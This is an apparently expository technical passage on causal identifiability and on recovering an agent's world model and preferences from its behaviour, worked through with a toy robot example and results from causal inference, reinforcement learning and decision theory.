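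The same calculation works for the robot's log, where all the relationships are linear. These are the effects of a docking:

| Graph, with arrows into D added | Effect on the chance of the light | Effect on the number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| A ← B ← C | 0 | 1.6 |
| A ← B → C | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Docking causes at least 1.6 extra messages in every graph, so that claim is an invariant of the class. The effect on the light could be zero. The smallest absolute value in the list is a lower bound on the size of the true effect, and Maathuis and colleagues use this bound to decide which genes to test first in the laboratory. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) notes that some essential graphs determine an effect completely, but that in general an analyst can get only such a list.

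Listing every graph soon becomes impractical, so Maathuis and colleagues also give a local method. It considers each set of neighbours that could be the parents of X without creating a new collider at X. For docking, the possible sets are the empty set, the chime alone or the light alone. They prove that this method always finds the same distinct effects as the full list, although it may not preserve the number of graphs that give each effect. This doesn't change the bound, and the counts would be probabilities only if the analyst had a reason to consider every graph in the class equally likely.

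### Hidden variables

The robot's log omits many things, such as a building timetable that might trigger both the chime and the docking. Omitting a hidden cause from the graph can be worse than leaving an arrow undirected. *Markov equivalence for ancestral graphs* (Ali, Richardson and Spirtes, 2009) gives an example with two randomised treatments for AIDS patients, AZT and Ap. AZT raises the risk of an infection, and Ap affects the CD4 count, a measure of the disease's progress. The patient's general health, which nobody records, affects both the infection and the CD4 count. AZT does not affect the CD4 count.

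No acyclic graph of arrows between the four recorded variables has exactly the right independences. Suppose that an analyst explains the link between infection and CD4 count with an arrow from the first to the second. This graph implies that AZT and the CD4 count are independent given the infection and Ap. They are actually dependent, because an infected patient who did not take AZT is more likely to have been in poor health, and so to have a low count. A standard analysis would therefore reject the graph and add an arrow from AZT to the CD4 count. The new graph can fit the data perfectly, but only if the effect of this arrow exactly cancels the effect that runs through the infection. Richardson and Spirtes (2002), in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, discuss the same structure and object that such an analysis conceals the absence of an effect. The selected graph does not show that the arrows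 from the infection and from AZT to the CD4 count are both artefacts.

Richardson and Spirtes's solution is the ancestral graph, which can represent hidden variables without including them. Here x → y means that x is a cause of y, possibly through other variables, and x ↔ y means that neither causes the other, typically because a hidden variable affects both. (Plain lines in these graphs represent the effects of sampling from a selected group, which the examples here leave aside.) The AIDS example becomes

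AZT → infection ↔ CD4 ← Ap,

which has exactly the right independences and no false arrows.

An ancestral graph is maximal if adding any edge would change the independences it implies, so every missing edge in a maximal graph corresponds to an independence. Richardson and Spirtes's simplest example of a non-maximal graph has four variables. Two of them are not adjacent, but they are not independent given any subset of the other two, so joining them with a double-headed arrow leaves the implied independences unchanged. Richardson and Spirtes prove that adding such arrows turns every ancestral graph into a unique maximal graph.

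Maximality alone does not select one graph per class. Every acyclic graph with only single-headed arrows is maximal, including A → B → C and its two equivalents. If we allow hidden variables, the same class also contains the maximal graphs A ↔ B → C and A ← B ↔ C. Ali and colleagues show that equivalent maximal graphs must agree on their adjacencies, their unshielded colliders and certain shielded colliders, and they give a fast test for equivalence.

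A partial ancestral graph summarises the whole class by keeping each arrowhead or tail that all members share and putting a circle at any end where they differ. *Markov Equivalence Classes for Maximal Ancestral Graphs* (Ali and Richardson, 2013) similarly uses an operation that joins ancestral graphs to give each class a unique graph. For the robot's log, the partial ancestral graph is A ∘–∘ B ∘–∘ C, so the data now leave open whether the chime and the docking have any causal influence on each other.

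With hidden variables allowed, the graph A → B ← C is no longer the only member of its class either. Its summary is A ∘→ B ←∘ C, because a hidden variable could account for either link. The arrowheads at B still rule out docking as a cause of the chime or the light. If the log for such a building also recorded battery charge (E), adjacent only to docking, the chime and the charge would be independent given docking, so B could not be a collider between them. Since the chime's edge has an arrowhead at B, the charge's edge must have a tail there, which gives B → E. Docking then causes charging in every graph in the class, whatever the hidden variables. Verma and Pearl call this a genuine cause.

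### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions about a system into three layers: what we would see by watching, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer does not determine the next. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one.

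A model always has a rival that matches it on observational data but predicts a different result for some intervention. If any of the variables depend on each other, the rival can have a single background variable that sets them all. In the robot's building, this could be a hidden timetable that fixes the chime, the docking and the light with exactly the recorded frequencies. Carrying the robot to the dock would then leave the chances of a chime and a light at 0.5. If the variables are independent, the rival can include a dependence that doesn't show in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment and a recovery that look like two unrelated coin flips. If everyone took the treatment, half of the patients would recover in a model where it does nothing, and three quarters would recover in the rival model.

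Even a randomised trial cannot separate some causal models. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both cases would produce the same trial results, but a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case and recovered without it in the second.

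The theorem is compatible with the finding that docking is a genuine cause of charging, because the finding depends on an extra assumption. A timetable could also reproduce that log, but the independence of chime and charge given docking would then be a coincidence of its parameters. The algorithms assume that there are no such coincidences, which is called faithfulness. Verma and Pearl report the usual defence, that parameters drawn at random produce such a coincidence with probability zero. This defence is less convincing for systems with a goal. A good thermostat, for example, keeps a room's temperature almost unrelated to the weather because the heating cancels the weather's effect.

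Assumptions about the graph can often supply what the data lack, so Bareinboim and colleagues do not regard their theorem as a case against causal inference. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) use the same theorem to explain uncertainty about how an AI system will act in a new environment, since different world models can fit its behaviour in the old one.

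### When the variables are unknown too

A causal graph is defined over a given set of variables, but an analyst who starts from camera images or the activity of a neural network has to learn the variables as well. Some ambiguity is unavoidable because, if the recordings are a function x = g(z) of hidden variables z, we can reorder or rescale the hidden variables and adjust g so that x stays the same. Fixing the order of the variables and giving each a variance of 1 is a harmless convention, like putting utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

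Other ambiguities matter more because they allow a model to blend separate causes. Suppose the sensors record linear mixtures of two causes, z₁ and z₂, which are independent standard normal variables. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables and explain the recordings just as well. An intervention can remove this ambiguity. If an experimenter holds z₁ at zero, the two blends become exact opposites. An analyst who assumes that the hidden variables are independent, and that the experiment changed only one of them, can therefore reject the blends. Only the order, signs and units of the variables remain undetermined.

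Two analysts may also divide the same system into different variables. Markov equivalence does not apply to their models, so *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) proposes a definition under which two models are equivalent if they agree on the essential causal information they can express with their common variables. It is harder to determine whether the remaining variables in one model have counterparts in the other. Levine describes Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents" as a first answer to this problem. Their work gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models with the same predictions must be translatable into each other, even if the conditions hold only approximately.

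## How far does behaviour determine an agent's world model?

A tester who knows an agent's goals, or supplies them, can work out from its choices every causal effect or transition probability that matters to those goals, if the set of tests is rich enough. With a poorer set, many different world models remain possible. The next section drops the assumption that the tester knows or supplies the goals.

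### Switch points

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The proof also gives a method for extracting the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a program bets each hour on whether the light in the robot's building will come on, earning 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. The chime summons the robot and docking turns on the light, so if someone sounds the chime by hand, the light comes on with probability 0.68. A tester wants to infer this probability, p, from the bets alone. If the tester sounds the chime and the program then bets that the light will come on, the tester learns only that p is at least one half.

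The tester can learn more by mixing two interventions. With probability q the tester sounds the chime, and otherwise holds the light off. The program knows q, but not which intervention the tester made. The light is on with probability pq. As the tester raises q from 0 to 1, an optimal program switches from betting that the light is off to betting that it is on at q* = 0.735. Both bets are equally good at that point, so pq* = 1/2 and p = 0.68.

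The general method works the same way. Let D₁ be the unknown advantage of one action over another under the intervention of interest. Let D₂ be the same difference under a second intervention that fixes everything the utility depends on, which the tester can calculate. Expected utilities mix in proportion to q, so the agent is indifferent when

q D₁ + (1 − q) D₂ = 0, which gives D₁ = −D₂ (1 − q*) / q*.

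In the example, D₂ = −1 and D₁ = p − (1 − p) = 0.36. The method needs a second intervention that reverses the agent's preference, so it fails if one action is best in all circumstances.

The tester can then mix silencing the chime with holding the light on, and find in the same way that the light's chance is 0.32. Since 0.68 and 0.32 differ, the chime affects the light. In the other two stories that fit the building's log, both numbers would be 0.5. Repeating the procedure for each variable while fixing all the others shows which variables are its parents and how it responds to them. For an optimal agent, Richens and Everitt prove that this recovers the causal graph and the joint distribution of everything that influences the utility, including variables the agent cannot observe. The exceptions have measure zero, and include cases where a variable changes only the spread of the payoffs, not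 their average, and so never affects which action is best.

An imperfect agent's behaviour reveals only an approximate model. If the program's bets can average up to 0.05 worse than the best bet, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.70 and q = 0.77, and the tester's estimate of p may be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.72. When the agent's regret is small, the error in the estimate grows in proportion to it. The tester could easily miss a weak effect altogether, such as a chime that changed the light's chance only from 0.49 to 0.51.

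This result is compatible with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem because the tester sees how the agent responds to interventions, not just how it behaves without them. But it rests on the strong assumption that the agent does well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, which is true of a bet but not of a robot's movements. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

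### Goals that take many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the hall, seeking from there and arriving at the dock on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

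The tester again looks for a switch point. Suppose that the robot's building follows model N and that the robot starts at the dock. The tester gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- begin by drifting, and then reach the dock on at most k of the next ten occasions when it seeks from the hall
- begin by seeking, and then reach the dock on more than k of those occasions.

The robot's first action shows which alternative it has chosen. In N, seeking from the hall succeeds with probability 0.6, so the chance of at most five successes is 37% and the chance of at most six is 62%. An optimal robot therefore chooses the second alternative when k is 5 and the first when k is 6, so the tester estimates the probability as 6/10.

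For a true probability P and an agent with failure rate δ on all goals of depth up to n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error bound is about 0.07 when P = 0.6, the failure rate is 10% and the depth is 101. An agent with a failure rate of 90% would need a depth of about 900 for the same bound. So even an agent that usually fails must know its environment well, as long as it keeps its failure rate below 100% on very deep goals. But the relative error can still be large for rare transitions, and the agent need not have learned those.

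If an agent is optimal only for goals that it can achieve on the next step, its policy puts no useful limit on any single transition probability. If a robot seeks when told to reach the dock on its next step, its choice shows that seeking is at least as likely to get it there as drifting, but both probabilities could be high or both low.

No realistic agent keeps its failure rate below a set limit on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that don't, training them in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed low. This is encouraging, although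 the environment was small and the agents did well on average.

The two papers recover different models. A transition model gives the chance that the chime and the light are both on in the next time step, but it doesn't show whether one causes the other within that step. An agent can pursue any goal in an unchanged environment without this causal knowledge, but it needs it if someone may intervene on the chime.

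### Random choices and hidden states

An agent could try to hide its knowledge by choosing at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that this doesn't work if the failure rate is below one half. The agent must then give the better alternative more than half of the probability whenever the two differ enough, so the tester can look for the point where the more probable first action changes. At a failure rate of one half, the agent could always toss a fair coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. For a transition probability P and n trials, the error is at most

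√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, with L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

With P = 0.6, δ = 0.1 and 100 trials, the bound is about 0.08.

The same bound holds when the agent cannot fully observe its state, and surprisingly even when all states look identical. An agent without a deadline can move at random after its first action, since it will eventually make the required number of attempts. Only the first choice requires skill, and choosing well requires the probability that the tester wants to know.

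Cifuentes points out that this result depends on stating the goals in terms of true states, so that the agent may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states. Rewarding speed might also invalidate the result, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. For someone testing a real system, the dependence on true states is probably the more serious limitation, because instructions usually concern things that the system can check.

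### Different models with the same best actions

The goals in these tests refer to specific outcomes, such as arriving at the dock after seeking. An ordinary reward r(s,a) does not depend on what happens next. Batra asks what a tester can learn from a perfect agent by setting every possible reward of this kind and recording all the best actions. These tests distinguish M from N, but they do not distinguish M from the following model, K:

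| Chance of being at the dock next | Model M | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, drift | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Hall, seek | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Dock, drift | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Dock, seek | 0.5 | 0.80 |

In K, seeking raises the chance of ending up at the dock by 0.08 from the hall and 0.24 from the dock, four fifths of the increases in M. But the robot also tends to stay where it is for longer in K, which makes the difference in value between the two places five fourths as large as in M, so the two changes cancel.

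For example, with the original reward and γ = 1/2, the best value at the dock rises from 1.5 under M to 1.75 under K, while the value in the hall stays at 0.5. The advantages of drifting are the same under both models, −0.05 in the hall and −0.15 at the dock, so a Boltzmann-rational robot would also seek equally often in each state under M and K. The models' predictions still differ, because a robot that always seeks spends half its time at the dock if M is true and two thirds if K is true.

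Batra proves that two models P and P′ have the same best actions for every reward r(s,a) if and only if some invertible matrix L, whose rows each sum to 1, satisfies

P′(s,a) = [ P(s,a) + (1/γ)(row s of L − I) ] L⁻¹ for every s and a.

Here P(s,a) is the row of probabilities for the next state and I is the identity matrix. For M and K, with the hall listed first, the rows of L are (1, 0) and (−0.25, 1.25), and the rows of L⁻¹ are (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8). In M, the row for drifting at the dock is (0.8, 0.2). Adding 2 × (−0.25, 0.25) gives (0.3, 0.7), and multiplying this by L⁻¹ gives (0.44, 0.56), which is the corresponding row in K.

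The proof uses rewards that make the agent indifferent between all its actions. For any list of values v, the tester can set

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Under P, every action is then optimal and v is the value function. If P′ always has the same best actions, every action must be optimal under P′ too, with some other value function w. This means that

w(s) − γ Σ p′(s′|s,a) w(s′) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

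For any fixed policy, this equation determines w as a linear function of v, so w = Lv for some matrix L. Since w doesn't depend on which policy the tester picked, the same L works for all of them. Substituting Lv for w and comparing the coefficients of v gives the formula above. So L converts the values of any policy under P into its values under P′, and all advantages are the same in the two models. A complete record of best actions therefore determines exactly how much better one action is than another, even though each observation shows only which action was chosen.

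Potential shaping also leaves advantages unchanged, but it changes only the reward, whereas here only the world model changes.

### The size of the class

With n states, L has n² entries, of which n(n − 1) are free because each row must sum to 1. If every transition probability in P is positive, every L close enough to the identity gives a valid model, and different choices of L give different models. Near such a P, the class therefore has dimension n(n − 1). A model with m actions in each state has mn(n − 1) free probabilities. For the robot, four numbers specify a model, and the models equivalent to M form a two-dimensional family.

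With m actions, the class has 1/m of the dimensions of the space of all models, so adding actions makes it smaller relative to that space. The class itself doesn't lose dimensions, so giving the robot a dozen more commands would not remove the ambiguity.

Batra describes the whole class but does not single out a member of it. A tester can check whether two models belong to the same class by computing L from any one policy and seeing whether the formula holds for every state and action. Choosing a canonical form would require a further rule, because the best actions give no reason to prefer M to K. But the advantages are invariants, so a tester can report them without choosing a canonical form.

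The class also depends on the discount factor. For M and K, the formula holds only when γ is exactly 1/2, so a tester who could make the robot more patient could tell them apart. A tester who ignores rewards that produce ties, and records only the cases with a single best action in every state, still finds the same class. But the tester needs the answers for infinitely many rewards, and how much a finite set would reveal is an open question.

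### Rewards for particular outcomes

Rewards that depend on the next state remove nearly all the ambiguity. Suppose the robot is in the hall, and the tester gives it −3 if it drifts and reaches the dock, 2 if it drifts and stays in the hall, and 0.1 whenever it seeks. Drifting earns 0 on average under M and 0.4 under K, so the robot seeks under M and drifts under K.

The same approach works for any two models that differ in the outcome of some action. The tester sets the rewards for the possible next states to average 0 under one model and 1 under the other, and offers a second action worth 0 for comparison. Batra proves that these rewards identify the transition probabilities of every action in every state with at least two actions.

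An agent has no choice to make in a state with only one action, but that state's transition probabilities can still affect its choices elsewhere by making the state more or less attractive to visit. Behaviour fails to reveal these probabilities only if a reward for visiting the state never makes any action worse than another. This happens, for example, if the agent's only choice is between two actions with identical effects. If at least one state offers a choice, models in which behaviour fails to reveal some of these probabilities have measure zero among those whose transition probabilities are all positive.

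Rewards that depend only on the current state reveal less than rewards of the form r(s,a), because the tester cannot penalise an action directly. State-only rewards cannot distinguish M, N and K, since seeking makes the dock more likely in all three. Rewards that also depend on the action reveal how much seeking raises that probability from the hall relative to from the dock. This ratio is 1 to 3 in both M and K, but 2 to 1 in N.

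For state rewards, Batra proves that two models are equivalent if and only if each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of rewards in both. A computer can check this condition, since there are finitely many deterministic policies and a finite list of linear inequalities defines each set. A direct formula gives all the equivalent models for rewards r(s,a), but no one has yet found one for state rewards.

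### Reading an agent's values

Some AI systems compute numerical Q-values, which a tester with access to the system can read. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study when these numbers determine the world model. For the robot, one goal is enough. Under M, the Q-value of drifting in the hall is 0.45, and the values of the two places are 0.5 and 1.5. If p is the chance of reaching the dock, then

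0.45 = ½ [ 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) ], so p = 0.4.

Under K, the Q-value is also 0.45, but the value of the dock is 1.75, which gives p = 0.32. The Q-values distinguish the two models because they include the level of the values, which advantages leave out.

With three places, the equation would have two unknowns, and the tester would need the Q-values for a second goal. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with random transitions, having as many goals as states is enough for almost all choices of reward. If each action always leads to the same next state, a single goal is almost always enough. The tester only has to find the state whose value matches the Q-value, and almost all rewards give every state a different value. Simple rewards can be exceptions. In a maze with one rewarded exit, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the tester can't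 tell from the Q-values which of them a move leads to. Adding a little random noise to the reward solves this.

A tester sometimes needs Q-values for more than one goal to identify the transition probabilities. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues construct environments in which the Q-values for one goal are not enough, even if the tester has them for every policy and every discount factor.

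Their extraction method, P-learning, adjusts a candidate world model until it agrees with the agent's Q-values. If there are too few goals to determine the model, the basic version for finite environments returns the compatible solution closest to its starting guess. This selection rule makes the result depend partly on a guess unrelated to the agent.

In experiments, a few goals were often enough to recover an accurate world model, even where the theorems require many. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted world model was only 0.00012. Policies planned using only this model were nearly optimal on new goals, including a target speed of rotation, although the agent had trained only on positions.

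They also trained two agents to drive a simulated car on a hill, one with goals for its position and the other with goals for its speed. The extracted world models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Agents with different goals can therefore have nearly the same world model, so we can infer little about an agent's goal from its model. However, the two models shared most of their error, some of which may come from the network design or the extraction method rather than from what the agents learned.

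### Agents that are competent only in places

General competence is a demanding assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic agent acts only on its current state and is not optimal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. They suggest testing one transition at a time. An agent that shops online, for example, may need to know exactly what the checkout button does but very little about the rest of the site.

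Their test resembles the one with ten attempts, but the alternatives are exactly r successes or exactly r + 1. For a success probability of 0.6 and ten attempts, an optimal agent first prefers the smaller number at r = 6, and the estimate is (6 + 0.5)/11, or 0.59. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, with δ below one half, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

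With δ = 0.05 this is about 0.06. The first term shrinks like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in the earlier theorem, but the second remains no matter how many attempts the goal includes.

The algorithm takes the true probability of a transition as input and certifies the transition only if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. It can therefore check whether an agent knows a probability that the tester already knows, but it cannot discover an unknown one. If a transition is not certified, the agent's competence elsewhere does not help. Lu and colleagues prove that, in that case, any attempt to build a consistent world model from the agent's behaviour must get the true dynamics wrong by a non-trivial amount.

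### Why the results do not conflict

The two theorems assume different tests, so their results are consistent even though a perfect agent's best actions are compatible with a whole class of models in one, while an agent that usually fails reveals its environment in the other.

| Result | What the tester sees | Goals or changes tested | Competence required | What this determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
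| Richens and Everitt | Chosen actions | One known utility, under all mixtures of local interventions | Low regret throughout | A causal model of what influences the utility |
| Richens and colleagues | Chosen actions | Deep goals that name outcomes | A failure rate below 1 on all of them | All transition probabilities, approximately |
| Batra | All best actions | Every reward r(s,a) | Perfect | A class of models linked by L |
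| Batra | All best actions | Every reward r(s,a,s′) | Perfect | Almost always the exact model |
| Letcher and colleagues | Numerical Q-values | Usually as many goals as states | Accurate values | All transition probabilities |
| Lu and colleagues | Chosen actions | Goals about one transition | A low failure rate on those goals | That transition only |

M and K show why the kind of test matters more than the agent's skill. A perfect robot would choose the same actions under both for every reward r(s,a). But if the tester asks it to seek from the hall ten times, the most likely number of arrivals at the dock is five under M and four under K. Counting arrivals tests the next state directly, as a reward r(s,a,s′) does. Even an imperfect robot could reveal the difference if the tester asked for enough attempts.

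### What the recovered model describes

According to the theorems of Richens and co-authors, an agent that succeeds at enough goals must have learned how its true environment works, so its policy contains that information. An auditor may be more interested in an agent with false beliefs. Richens and co-authors show that if such an agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own world model, their method returns that model with the same error bound. Suppose that the building follows N but the robot believes M. From the robot's switch points, a tester would infer that it believes seeking from the hall succeeds half of the time, and could discover the mistake by measuring the true rate of 60%.

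This works only if the robot plans well. If it knows the right probabilities but miscalculates, the tester may underestimate what it knows or attribute a false belief to it.

These results also don't show how the agent stores its world model, or whether it stores one at all. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Levine makes the same point about the earlier theorem. A lookup table with the right first action for every goal would do as well on the ten-attempt test as a robot that simulates each attempt in advance, and the tester would extract the same probabilities from both.

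## Can beliefs and goals be told apart when both are unknown?

A tester cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its goals using its choices alone, because a change in beliefs can exactly offset a change in goals. The methods in the previous section avoided this problem because the tester knew the agent's goals or supplied them. A tester who knows neither the beliefs nor the goals needs an assumption about one of them, or evidence other than choices.

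### Trading probability for utility

Suppose the robot can store charge for use during a power cut or at other times. It puts the chance of a cut at 0.2, and a unit of charge is worth 10 to it during a cut and 1 otherwise. A second robot puts the chance at 0.5 and values a unit at 4 during a cut and 1.6 otherwise. If a plan provides x units during a cut and y units otherwise, its expected utility is

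0.2 × 10x + 0.8 × 1y = 2x + 0.8y for the first robot

0.5 × 4x + 0.5 × 1.6y = 2x + 0.8y for the second robot.

The robots therefore make the same choice between any two plans. Both would give up one unit during a cut to gain three units when there is no cut, but not to gain two.

The same trade works with any number of states, as Baccelli shows in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019). Suppose that probabilities p and utilities u describe an agent's choices, and let q be any other distribution that gives every state a positive probability. Then q and the utilities

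u′(s,x) = u(s,x) p(s)/q(s)

describe the choices equally well, because q(s)u′(s,x) = p(s)u(s,x) for every state s and payoff x. Choices depend only on these products.

Watching the robots learn does not help either. Suppose both hear a warning that they consider four times as likely before a power cut as at other times. By Bayes' rule, the first robot's probability of a cut rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.8. For both robots, a unit of charge during a cut now has ten times the expected value of a unit otherwise, since 0.5 × 10 is ten times 0.5 × 1, and 0.8 × 4 is ten times 0.2 × 1.6.

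### Savage's convention

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory rules this trade out only if utility is state-independent, meaning that a payoff has the same utility in every state. The theory starts from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns a payoff to each state. If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent maximises expected utility for some utility function and probability distribution. Baccelli explains that without state-independent utility, the distribution is not unique. The axioms don't require state-independence, because they concern preferences, and the rescaled utilities u′ represent the same preferences. Baccelli quotes Edi Karni, who calls state-independent utility a convention that "lacks choice-behavioral implications". Adopting this convention selects one representative of each equivalence class.

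The convention's main advantage is that it makes beliefs measurable. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) uses it to determine utilities first, from choices between acts that have the same outcome in every state, and then beliefs, from choices between acts whose outcomes vary by state.

Sometimes there is also good reason to think the convention is true. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets a payoff of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, the researchers could then infer how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

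The convention is much less plausible when the states themselves matter to the agent. Someone who buys a lot of flood insurance may overestimate the risk of a flood, or may need money more after one.

The convention of treating a payoff's value as constant can also give different results depending on the payoff. Baccelli gives an example based on work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't, and that a person is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If we treat the value of a dollar as constant, the event has probability 1/2, and the person values a euro twice as much if the event doesn't happen. If we instead treat the value of a euro as constant, the event has probability 1/3. Both descriptions fit all the person's choices,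 so the convention gives a single answer only after we choose a currency.

Frank Ramsey tried to avoid such problems by starting from an "ethically neutral" event, meaning that the person doesn't care whether it happens. Baccelli objects that this assumes neutrality, which choices between bets cannot establish. Like the choice of anchor actions described earlier, treating an event as neutral is a harmless convention for labelling preferences, but anyone who uses it to report beliefs has to justify it.

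### Evidence beyond ordinary bets

One alternative is to ask what the agent would choose if the probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives probabilities and state-dependent utilities together from an agent's actual preferences and its preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. If we tell the two robots to assume a 0.5 chance of a power cut, the first will value a unit during a cut ten times as much as a unit otherwise, and the second two and a half times as much. We can infer the robots' utilities from these ratios, and then their probabilities from their ordinary choices.

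*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) argues that the 1983 system doesn't guarantee a unique answer because it depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution. It develops another system, originally by Karni and Schmeidler, that guarantees a unique answer. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises their result, using a second set of preferences between lotteries over state-prize pairs. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, instead accept that many distributions fit and give a reason from economic theory to select one.

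Hypothetical choices are informative only if the agent takes the stated probability at face value. If the second robot treats the statement as evidence, like the warning above, it may adopt a probability of 0.8 and make the same choices as the first.

Agents that can influence the state provide evidence of another kind. Suppose the robot can take precautions, so that the chance of a power cut is 0.2 under one plan and 0.6 under another. A rival description that multiplies the probabilities of the two states by k₁ and k₂, and divides their utilities by the same factors, must still have probabilities that sum to 1 under both plans:

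0.2k₁ + 0.8k₂ = 1 and 0.6k₁ + 0.4k₂ = 1.

The only solution is k₁ = k₂ = 1, so there is no rival. Baccelli proves the general result for n states. If state-independent utility fits the choices, and the agent's acts lead to n linearly independent probability distributions, then no state-dependent utility fits. The proof assumes that utilities don't depend on the chosen act and that exerting influence doesn't itself lower utility.

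The result also covers some agents that cannot influence the state, such as a cautious agent that judges each act by the worst of several probability distributions. The worst distribution depends on the act, so the same equations apply. But Baccelli warns that such a set of distributions may reflect the agent's caution as well as its beliefs.

### Fixing the beliefs instead

Economists who study decisions over time often restrict beliefs instead of utilities. They assume "rational expectations", which means that the agent's probabilities are the true ones, so the analyst can estimate them from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but some restriction is unavoidable because the robot's policy has only two free numbers, while its reward function, world model and discount factor have nine in total.

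An analyst who assumes rational expectations can mistake false beliefs for preferences. If a driver avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, an analyst who assumes that she knows the roads will conclude that she dislikes the bridge. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints when the model omits relevant parts of the state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that behaviour may not show whether a variable affects an agent's beliefs, preferences or both. The paper separates the two by assuming that one part of the agent's memory affects only preferences.

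### When rationality is unknown too

The power-cut example assumes that both robots choose perfectly, given what they believe and want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

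Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. For a robot that always seeks, three compatible pairs are:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for seeking, 0 for drifting | Choose the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for seeking, 0 for drifting | Choose the action with the lowest immediate reward |
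| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Always seek, whatever the reward |

None of these pairs mentions the dock, which may be what the robot is really after.

Testing the robot in more environments doesn't help. The earlier rewiring test could tell the dock reward from the seeking reward only because we assumed that the robot plans well. Without that assumption, and with the wiring counted as part of the state, all three explanations still fit the robot's behavior after the rewiring, with small changes. The rational explanation, for example, now rewards seeking before the rewiring and drifting afterwards.

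It is then hard to act well on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and co-authors to show that, for any policy a helper adopts, some reward function makes that policy's regret at least half of the largest possible regret.

### Does simplicity favour the intended explanation?

A natural response is to prefer the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given computer language.

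Their argument starts from the fact that running a planner on its reward function produces the policy. A program for any compatible pair therefore needs only a few more instructions to produce the policy. Similarly, a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce any pair in the table. For example, the rational pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. If these conversions add at most c bits in total, each pair in the table is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner's response to it also adds at most c bits, so there is an explanation similar in length to the intended one but with exactly the opposite reward.

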